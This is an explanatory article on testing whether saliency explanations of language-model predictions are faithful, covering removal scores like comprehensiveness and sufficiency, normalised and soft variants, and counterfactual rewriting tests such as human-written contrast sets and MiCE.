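# Testing saliency explanations with perturbed examples and token-level rationales

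## What a saliency explanation claims and how an edited input can test it

A saliency explanation marks certain words in a text as the ones a language model relied on for a prediction. Developers use such explanations to find faults in their models, and people who have to act on a prediction use them to decide whether to trust it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst case.

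Researchers test explanations of a model's prediction with perturbed examples, which are edited copies of the original input. If the model relied on a word, changing that word should change what the model does, and changing an unrelated word should not. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the edit and interpreting the result.

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive rather than negative. Which words did it rely on, and how could we check?

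### Token scores and rationales

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A saliency method gives each input token a score for its importance to one prediction. For the review above, a method might give "superb" 0.6, "but" 0.2, "acting" 0.1, "thin" −0.4 and everything else roughly zero (these numbers are invented). A positive score means the token pushed the model toward its answer, and a negative score means it pushed the model away from that answer.

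Gradient methods measure how much the model's output would change if a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, changed slightly. This gives one number per embedding dimension. To get a single score per word, Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, multiply each number by the embedding's value in that dimension and add up the results.

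A gradient can be close to zero for a word that matters, because the output may have levelled off by the time the word is fully present. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients to address this problem. The method adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank baseline, such as an all-zero embedding, to the real input. The resulting scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

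Many models already compute attention weights, which set how much each position in the text contributes to the next step of the computation. By that stage, the vector at a position already mixes in its neighbours, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) point out in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*. The vector for "movie" might be 80% "movie" and 20% "the" and "good", so a high weight at that position also gives weight to "the" and "good".

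*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random words missing and records the model's output on each. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

Leave-one-out deletes one token at a time and uses the change in the model's output as that token's score. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied it to sentiment classifiers and other models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*.

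This is still current practice. The 2026 paper *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, for example, compares gradient scores, occlusion (masking or replacing tokens and measuring the change) and LIME-style linear models on six large language models.

A rationale is a set of input tokens that serves as the evidence for a prediction. To get one from saliency scores, researchers usually sort the tokens by score and keep the top k. With k = 1 the rationale for the review is "superb". With k = 2 it is "superb" and "but" if the scores are sorted with their signs, or "superb" and "thin" if they are sorted by absolute value. Negative scores are common enough for this choice to matter. Li and colleagues found a score of −0.90 for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence labeled negative, because the model did better on it without the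 word. Their score measures support for the correct label, while most tests in this literature use the label the model predicted.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. These snippets are human rationales, and the top-k tokens from a saliency method are a model rationale.

Saliency methods often disagree. Ding and Koehn show three gradient-based methods assigning different scores to the words in "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" when the same model predicts "are" as the next word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction into per-feature scores, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Anyone using these scores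 needs a way to tell which to believe.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model relied on, or by its plausibility, the degree to which it agrees with what people would mark as evidence. The distinction is easy to miss when the model relies on roughly the same evidence a person would, because the two then coincide.

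The words a model relies on differ from the words an annotator would mark when the model has learned something odd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. "Posting" therefore seems to be the right word to mark when explaining this classifier, even though no annotator would mark it as evidence of atheism.

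That conclusion is tentative because part of the evidence is itself a saliency explanation. Wang and Culotta (2020) provide a cleaner case in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. They trained a logistic regression on film reviews. The model adds up one weight per word, so anyone can see which words it relies on. It gave "spielberg" a large positive weight because Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews. In a review with the phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg", a person would probably mark "smoothly". But a faithful explanation has to give "spielberg" a substantial score. A method that left it out to look sensible would hide the model's reliance on the name, which the developer needs to know about.

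An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither user performance nor agreement with human rationales can establish faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues note that in their own benchmark, overlap with the annotators' marks measures plausibility, not whether the model used those words.

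### What stands in for the model's reasoning

One can read the weights of a logistic regression to see what it relies on, but a neural network has no comparable set of weights. People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot supply correct explanations to compare against. They can only say what the model should have relied on, which is especially unhelpful when the model is wrong and somebody wants to know why.

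Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. They concede that there is no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is, or of how to compare two such processes. Researchers rely on tests instead, which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to three assumptions. They present these as the field's working assumptions and explicitly decline to vouch for the one about linearity.

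The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a saliency method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Ding and Koehn based a test on this by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one and comparing the explanations for the two models.

The *prediction assumption*, which matters most for edited inputs, is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Suppose a researcher makes a small edit to the review and the classifier still labels it "positive". By the assumption, the reasoning has stayed the same. The explanation is supposed to represent that reasoning, so if it changes, the method is unfaithful. Ding and Koehn apply this to pairs such as "The nun bought the son a gift because" and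 "The woman bought the boy a gift because". If a model predicts "she" next in both, it should be using the same cue, so the scores should match position by position.

Inferring similar reasoning from a similar decision is the weak step, because a model can reach the same answer for a different reason without any visible difference in its output. "Similar" is also vague for text, since a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way every pixel of an image can be slightly brightened. The assumption is much more useful for rejecting a bad method than for confirming a good one, because one clear counterexample is enough to disprove faithfulness, while proving it would take a very large number of inputs.

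The debate over attention shows how much a conclusion about an explanation can depend on the choice of assumption. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took a negative film review in which a model attended to "waste", constructed a different set of attention weights that focused on "was", and got essentially the same output. Because the two explanations of one decision were incompatible, they thought both had failed. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded by testing the learned weights in simpler networks with no access to neighbouring words. The weights were useful to those networks, which suggests that they carry some information about importance. Jacovi and Goldberg read the first paper as relying on the prediction assumption and the second as relying more on the model assumption.

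Finally, the *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Anyone who presents a heat-map of token scores assumes something like this. It is false for the film review if the classifier handles "but" correctly, because that word changes how much the two halves count. Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, and they ask for tests that report a degree of faithfulness for a given model, task or kind of input.

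### Four edits to one sentence

If a saliency method identifies "superb" as the reason for the positive label, researchers have four main ways to test that claim.

| Test | What the model reads | Expected result if the method is right |
|---|---|---|
| Removal test | "the plot is thin but the acting is" | Confidence in "positive" falls |
| Rewriting test | "the plot is thin but the acting is wooden" | The label flips to negative |
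| Consistency test | "the story is thin but the acting is superb" | The label stays positive and "superb" stays on top |
| Planted-cue test | "zorp the plot is thin but the acting is superb", after training in which "zorp" always meant negative | The label is negative and the method now names "zorp" |

If deleting "superb" leaves the model's confidence unchanged, the word was probably not needed, though "but the acting" might be enough for the model to answer correctly. A drop in confidence would support the explanation, but the deletion also leaves a sentence fragment, and a model that has seen few fragments may lose confidence for that reason alone. A second edit keeps only "superb" to test whether the model can still answer. DeYoung and colleagues call the score for the first edit comprehensiveness and the score for the second sufficiency.

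Replacing "superb" with "wooden" keeps the sentence complete. If the model's label stays the same, "superb" is unlikely to have been decisive. If the label changes, the model is clearly sensitive to the word in that position, but the change may be partly due to "wooden", a strongly negative word that could have changed the label no matter which word it replaced.

By contrast, replacing "plot" with "story" should change nothing important. If the label stays the same but the top score moves from "superb" to "story", either the method is unstable or the classifier treats "story" differently from "plot", perhaps because it appeared mostly in favourable reviews. The saliency scores alone are not enough to determine which.

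The planted cue removes much of that doubt. The experimenter adds a meaningless word, such as "zorp", to some of the training reviews, labels all of those reviews negative, and confirms that adding the word to a new review turns the prediction negative. The explanation should then identify the planted word, so a method that still highlights "superb" is wrong. However, this tests the method only on a model trained to depend on one conspicuous token, and a method that finds "zorp" may do worse at finding the subtler cues an ordinary classifier uses.

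Sundararajan and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2017, mostly with images. No empirical test they could think of could distinguish artefacts of perturbing the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

### Several measurements under one name

These tests do not all measure the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey list "several inequivalent ways" in which researchers have measured faithfulness. One is to remove the top tokens and record the drop. Another is to check whether the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. A third, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. Other ways are to retrain the model on data without the top-scoring features, or to check that an explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights.

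A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Integrated gradients pass the adding-up check by construction for any suitably smooth model, so passing it is no evidence that deleting "superb" would change the output more than deleting other words. Sarpong and Commey, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues, report that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. Scoring details can also bias the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that in tests where a token's score sets its chance of staying in the input, a method with larger average scores keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone.

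Some of this disagreement arises because explanations compare the input with different alternatives, and it doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients give each feature half the credit when the comparison input has both features at 0, but give the second feature all the credit when only the second is 0. Both results are correct for the comparison used. Likewise, how much "superb" mattered may depend on whether the alternative is a gap or "wooden".

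One response is to include the edit in the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a particular model, family of edits and tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those edits to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered edits of that kind. This definition is much more precise than "reflects the model's reasoning", but under it no single number can settle whether an explanation is faithful.

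Researchers thus favor four kinds of test: deleting the marked words, rewriting them so that the answer flips, making edits that should leave the reason intact, or training the model on a known cue. They disagree about whether a model's reaction to an unfamiliar input reveals anything about how it handled the original, whether the choice of edit determines which saliency method scores best, and whether a changed explanation shows that the method is faulty or that the model has changed.

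## Deleting the named tokens should lower the model's confidence

A removal test is appealing mainly because nobody has to know the right explanation in advance. It compares the model's output before and after the edit, so it works even when the model relies on something no annotator would mark, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. It also takes little compute. DeYoung and colleagues contrast it with checking a method against leave-one-out, which takes one run of the model per token.

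### From contrast examples to two scores

Researchers deleted human-chosen evidence from texts to improve classifiers before they used deletion to test saliency explanations. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had annotators highlight the evidence for each label so that a classifier could learn from fewer documents. Deleting a highlighted passage produces a contrast example, and the classifier learns to be less confident of the label on this copy than on the original.

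In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues kept the construction but used it to test explanations. They delete the tokens in the model rationale, leave the model as it is, and count the fall in confidence in the rationale's favour. Let $x$ be the input, $r$ the rationale, and $m(x)_j$ the probability of class $j$, the class the model predicts on the full input. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness score} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

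$$\text{sufficiency score} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. A high comprehensiveness score means the model needed those tokens, and a low sufficiency score means those tokens were enough for it.

Suppose the classifier gives "the plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.92 probability of being positive. Three rationales might score as follows, where the probabilities for the edited copies are invented.

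| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness score | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| "superb", "thin" | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| "plot" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

"Superb" does better than "plot" on both scores. Its sufficiency score is slightly negative because keeping only "superb" also removes "thin", which counted against the positive label.

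In the middle row, "thin" did influence this classifier, so a method that sorts tokens by absolute value correctly includes it, but including it makes both scores worse. The scores measure support for the predicted class, so they worsen when a rationale includes evidence that affected the model's output but was outweighed.

### How many tokens to delete

Most saliency methods score every token, so researchers have to choose how many of the top-scoring tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues set this number, k, separately for each dataset, at the average length of its human rationales. Annotators marked on average about 82 of 774 tokens in the film reviews and about 5 of 21 in a dataset of short sentence pairs. Fixing k prevents a method from doing better just by selecting more tokens. But k then depends on how much text people highlight, while a classifier might rely on three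 words of a review or on three hundred.

To avoid depending on one cut-off, they also delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the falls. The idea comes from Samek and colleagues' work on image classifiers, which removed regions of a picture in order of importance and tracked the output. The averaged score is

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

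where $|B|$ is the number of cut-offs, here five, and $r_k$ holds the tokens up to the k-th one. The name for this is the area over the perturbation curve. If the five deletions lower the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50, the falls sum to 1.55 and the score is 1.55/6, or about 0.26. The divisor is six because the sum includes a step at which nothing is gone yet. A method gains by ranking the decisive tokens first, since they are then missing at every later step. The averaged sufficiency score works the same way, with the top tokens kept instead of deleted.

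### What ERASER found

The seven datasets range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to clinical trial reports that average almost 4,800 tokens. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues took one trained classifier and ranked its input tokens by attention, by gradient, by LIME and at random, averaging the random results over ten runs. Since the classifier is the same each time, any difference in the scores comes from the order of the tokens. They measured plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the tokens people marked rank near the top.

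On the film reviews, where the classifier was very accurate, the results were:

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods beat random numbers on both scores. Attention agrees best with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness score of the three. LIME has the highest, though it agrees with people barely more than random numbers do. If the scores measure faithfulness, someone who chose the method with the most sensible-looking highlights would have chosen the wrong one here.

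That split does not hold on every dataset. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, LIME came first on all three measures, and attention did worse than random numbers on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention scored almost the same as random numbers on both scores, while LIME's comprehensiveness score was 0.212, against 0.034 for random numbers.

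The scores are also uninformative when the classifier is poor. On the clinical-trial reports, the classifier reached an F1 of only 0.43, and no ranking had a comprehensiveness score above 0.046.

LIME's lead also calls for some caution. Testing by deleting words may favour LIME, because it learns from copies of the text with words missing, which are similar to the copies used in the test.

### When two words carry the same evidence

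A model might output 0.9 for "positive" if a review contains "superb" or "moving", and 0.1 otherwise. If a review contains both words, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both lowers it by 0.8. Leave-one-out would therefore give both words a score of zero, the same as "the".

Now take a model that outputs 0.9 only if both words are present.

| Rationale | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
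|---|---|---|
| "superb" | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0 | comprehensiveness 0.8, sufficiency 0.8 |
| "superb", "moving" | comprehensiveness 0.8, sufficiency 0 | comprehensiveness 0.8, sufficiency 0 |
| "the" | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.8 | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.8 |

When either word is enough, the comprehensiveness score cannot distinguish "superb" from "the", and only the sufficiency score shows that "superb" matters. When both words are needed, "superb" alone gets the best possible comprehensiveness score even though it is only half of the evidence. A high comprehensiveness score therefore shows that the model needed the tokens in the rationale, but despite the score's name, the rationale may still be incomplete. This is a good reason to report both scores.

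This kind of redundancy is common in real text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator marked. That rationale scored 0.001 on comprehensiveness because the other attack was enough to sustain the model's prediction.

### How human rationales score

Researchers often treat human rationales as the standard for model rationales. Carton and colleagues tested how well human rationales do on removal tests, using six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a large pretrained network. They report sufficiency on a reversed scale and count negative differences as zero. The figures below are converted back so that lower is better.

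Human rationales did not consistently score well. With RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness scores were between about 0.3 and 0.5. RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall, but on five of the six datasets its confidence fell more than that of logistic regression or a random forest when the input was only the human rationale. The same rationale can therefore score worse with a more accurate model.

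One e-SNLI example pairs a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with the claim that he is "laying" on it. The annotator marked those two verbs. Deleting them sharply lowered the model's confidence, but so did deleting everything else. Carton and colleagues think the model had not learned how the two verbs relate. The scores are also consistent with a model that needed both the verbs and the words around them, as in the right-hand column above.

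Some scores reflect only what the model predicts by default. In the Wikipedia data, annotators marked personal attacks, so a polite comment has an empty rationale. The model predicts "no attack" even when it reads nothing at all, and the empty rationale therefore gets an almost perfect sufficiency score. To correct for this, Carton and colleagues measure how much confidence there was to lose. Their null difference is

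$$N = \max(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid \varnothing))$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\varnothing$ is the empty input. The normalised comprehensiveness score is the raw score divided by $N$. Normalised sufficiency works out as one minus the raw sufficiency score divided by $N$. They clip both to between 0 and 1, and higher is better for both.

If the film classifier gives the empty input a confidence of 0.50, then $N$ is 0.42, and dividing by it raises the comprehensiveness score for "superb" from 0.37 to 0.88. If the confidence on the empty input were 0.85, $N$ would be only 0.07, and a fall of just 0.06 would give a normalized score of 0.86.

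Normalisation explained some of the odd results. The empty rationales for polite comments now scored badly on sufficiency, as they should. In the fact-checking data, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter much more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of that gap. A similar gap remained in the film reviews, so the model's default prediction can't fully explain the gap there.

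Two problems remain after the correction. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the normalised scores kept changing with further training, so the same rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model. A model can also lose confidence without becoming less accurate. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, keeping only the human rationale lowered RoBERTa's confidence by about 0.15 but raised its accuracy. On short film-review snippets, confidence fell by nearly the same amount, and accuracy fell too.

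Carton and colleagues also test for redundancy by dropping a growing random share of a rationale's tokens and recomputing both scores at each step. A rationale is redundant if the model can still reach its answer from the remaining tokens alone, and can also keep its answer when those tokens are removed and the dropped ones are left in the text. Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks showed this pattern. On MultiRC, the remaining tokens quickly stopped being enough, and the dropped ones did not help the model much on their own. This makes sense because MultiRC questions are written to require several sentences at once.

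### Deleting in proportion to importance

Deleting the top k tokens ignores most of what a saliency method reports. If one method scores two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and another scores them 0.5 each, a test that deletes both cannot tell the methods apart. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead erase part of every token. They go through the numbers in a token's embedding and set some of them to zero at random:

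$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q)$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's embedding, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. For sufficiency, $q$ is the token's saliency score $a_i$, which must lie between 0 and 1. For comprehensiveness, $q$ is $1-a_i$. If "superb" has a score of 0.6, it keeps about 60% of its embedding in the sufficiency test and 40% in the comprehensiveness test. If "plot" has a score of 0.05, it keeps about 5% in the first test and 95% in the second. This method doesn't require choosing k, and Zhao and Aletras hoped that partial erasure would also keep the input closer to the training data.

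With $X'$ for the perturbed input and $N$ for the null difference, the soft scores are

$$\text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid X) - p(\hat{y}\mid X'))}{N}$$

$$\text{Soft-NS} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid X) - p(\hat{y}\mid X'))}{N}$$

for comprehensiveness and sufficiency respectively. Each formula uses its own version of $X'$, and higher is better for both.

Zhao and Aletras compared these with the ordinary scores using diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues' measure of how often a score ranks a saliency method's explanation above a random one for the same input. Across five saliency methods and four datasets, diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

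This is a clear improvement, but from a low starting point, since random guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary scores may fall below that partly because ties count as failures, and setting negative differences to zero makes ties more likely. A soft score that ranks real explanations above random ones 53% of the time is still a weak measure, unless the explanations themselves are hardly better than random. Diagnosticity can't distinguish between those two possibilities because it assumes that saliency methods beat random numbers.

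### Keeping the amount of text constant

Zhao and Shan later adapted the soft scores to models that generate text. Such a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so they measure how far the whole distribution moves, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P,P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v}-\sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Soft-NC becomes the distance caused by erasing the important tokens, divided by the distance caused by blanking the entire input. Soft-NS becomes the fraction of that blank-input distance that is avoided by keeping the important tokens.

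These scores still favour methods that keep more of the text, since the expected number of surviving tokens is the sum of the saliency scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this bias in January 2026. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients kept 18 words on average and random scores kept 80. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, while no established saliency method in the comparison got more than 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, a new method from the same paper, did better than random, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words. Since random scores beat integrated gradients in this way, the test is mostly measuring how much text is left.

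The correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.25. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.45. The order stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. The test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

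Random scores then fell to last place on sufficiency, as they should. They averaged 0.427 across five datasets on Llama, while the saliency methods averaged 0.459 to 0.505. Random scores also came last on Mistral, another open model.

Comprehensiveness is less reassuring, because the ranking of methods is much less settled than the averages suggest. On Llama, Grad-ELLM had the highest average at 0.919, but random scores got 0.779, ahead of attention and two other methods. These averages depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where scores ran from 1.56 to 2.40 because a half-erased prompt can change the output more than a blank one. On the other four datasets, no score exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, attention and a method called value zeroing lead at about 0.57, with Grad-ELLM at 0.55 and random scores at 0.50.

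*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* also reports that saliency methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about 0.5. The model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the wrong tokens highest, but the experiments do not show which explanation is right.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use the uncorrected soft scores to compare their method with nine others. On one dataset, HETA gets a Soft-NC of 10.3, and none of the others gets more than 2.05. The comparison has no random baseline and no count of the words each method kept, so it's hard to know how much of that gap reflects better explanations. Some of the other Soft-NC values are negative, which a ratio of distances can't be, so the numbers must be on a different scale from the one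 above.

### Removal tests on generated text

Unlike a classifier's single label, a chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long. One option is to keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it remains as parts of the prompt are removed. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) replace the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scored sentence, and record the probability of the original output after each replacement. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better, because it means the probability fell sooner.

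They used the test to argue that explanations should follow the model's intermediate steps. In a maths word problem, a sentence of the prompt may affect the final answer only through a sum the model worked out earlier in its response. Existing methods add up the prompt's direct influence and miss this indirect influence. Including it improved the result in all 40 comparisons on maths problems. For one method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the area fell from 0.285 to 0.221.

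The alternative is to let the model write a new answer. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a short biography. They then picked a sentence from the biography and used each method to identify the facts behind it. The model wrote one new answer from those facts alone and another from all the other facts.

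To check whether the chosen sentence survived, they mainly use a separate model that judges whether the new text implies it. They also tried the similarity of the closest new sentence and the probability of the original sentence given the shortened prompt. Comprehensiveness here is how much survives after the named facts are deleted, so lower is better, whereas in ERASER higher is better. For Llama, the table shows how much survives with only the named facts minus how much survives without them, so higher is better.

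| Method | Implied by new text | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching strings | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| New method (ESCI) | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching picks facts whose wording resembles the output, without using the model, yet it scores best on probability by a wide margin. The facts it picks may even be the right ones, since writing a biography from a list of facts is largely copying. If so, this task is poorly suited to comparing saliency methods, because an explanation can do well on it without any information about the model.

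Rezaee and colleagues take the negative gaps for random selection as a sign that arbitrary subsets of facts degrade the output. Subset size is probably part of the reason for these gaps. Their random baseline picks only a few facts, so whichever facts it picks, the model has much less information when it gets only those than when it gets all the others. The amount of retained text matters here, as it did for the soft scores.

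Large language models can also supply missing facts from their training. Without the facts ESCI named, Llama's new biographies still scored 0.512 for implying the chosen sentence, compared with 0.620 when given only those facts. Part of that 0.512 arises because the scoring allows only "implied" or "contradicted", so a biography that omits the point does not score zero. But if the model learned someone's birthplace in training, deleting it from the prompt may not change the answer, even if the model used the prompt the first time.

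## Rewriting the named tokens should change the answer

A rewriting test replaces the tokens named in an explanation with tokens of different meaning and checks whether the prediction flips. Suppose a model is writing a biography from a prompt that includes the person's birthplace. If the model might give the correct birthplace without the prompt, replacing it is more informative than deleting it. If "Lima" is changed to "Oslo" and the new biography gives Oslo, the birthplace almost certainly came from the prompt.

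Rewriting tokens can also keep the text fluent, whereas deleting them often leaves a fragment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested this on Gemma, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They counted an edited sentence as unfamiliar if Gemma assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an off-the-shelf version of Gemma, masking the tokens that one gradient method ranked highest made 94.8% of film-review sentences unfamiliar, and deleting them made 19.9% unfamiliar. Having another language model rewrite the same tokens made between 1.4% and 8.3% unfamiliar. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews, every kind of edit made only about 1% or less of the sentences unfamiliar, so rewriting had little advantage by this measure.

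### Edits written by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise texts so that a different label became correct. The originals and their revisions make up counterfactually augmented data. Workers revising film reviews had to make the opposite label apply, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. This left 60 reviews with no acceptable revision, and the researchers kept one revision of each of the other 2,440.

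They also took 2,500 pairs from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers changed one sentence of a pair at a time and wrote a version for each of the other two labels. Three different workers then checked each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After discarding about 9% of the data, they had 9,064 revised pairs. The whole project cost $10,778.

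People often edit different parts of a text to change its label. When two workers revised the same review, both changed an average of only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. This overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones. A human revision is therefore one of many possible edits, and a saliency method that highlights other tokens may still be right.

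Editing a review to change its true label does not always change a model's prediction. A support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) was 80% accurate on original reviews but 51% accurate on revised ones. It gave large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers revising the reviews had little reason to edit. The accuracy of BERT, a pretrained neural network, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

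*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses contrast sets, which are small groups of edited copies of one test example, usually with a different correct label. (Zaidan and colleagues' similarly named contrast examples only delete text.) Experts, in most cases the people who had built the dataset, wrote the edits without looking at any model's predictions, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. They covered ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 edits each. Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits for grammatical parsing took about fifteen.

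Gardner and colleagues checked whether the edits had made the task harder by testing themselves on examples that others in the group had written. Their accuracy on film reviews was 94.3% before editing and 93.9% after. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%, so some of those edits probably did make the questions harder. BERT classified both versions correctly for 77.8% of the film reviews. Since there are only two labels, its prediction must have flipped on at least that share. On the parsing data, a model got both versions right only 17.3% of the time.

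### Searching for the smallest edit

People write edits that change the correct label, whereas a test of an explanation needs edits that change the model's label. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, search for these automatically. MiCE has two stages:

1. *Training the editor.* MiCE masks 20% to 55% of a text's tokens, choosing those with the largest gradients for the label. It then trains a gap-filling language model to restore the text from the label and the remaining words.
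2. *Finding an edit.* MiCE gives the editor a different label, masks the tokens with the largest gradients and samples 15 ways to fill the gaps. A binary search adjusts the share of masked tokens to find a small edit that flips the classifier. If nothing flips it, MiCE keeps the three most promising edits and tries again, for up to three rounds.

MiCE flipped the prediction on every film review, on 99.2% of newsgroup posts and on at least 91.5% of reading-comprehension questions. The film-review edits changed about 17% of the words, or around 40 words in a 230-word review. When the editor was trained on randomly masked text, its edits were about 50% larger. The edited reviews were about as predictable to a second language model as the originals.

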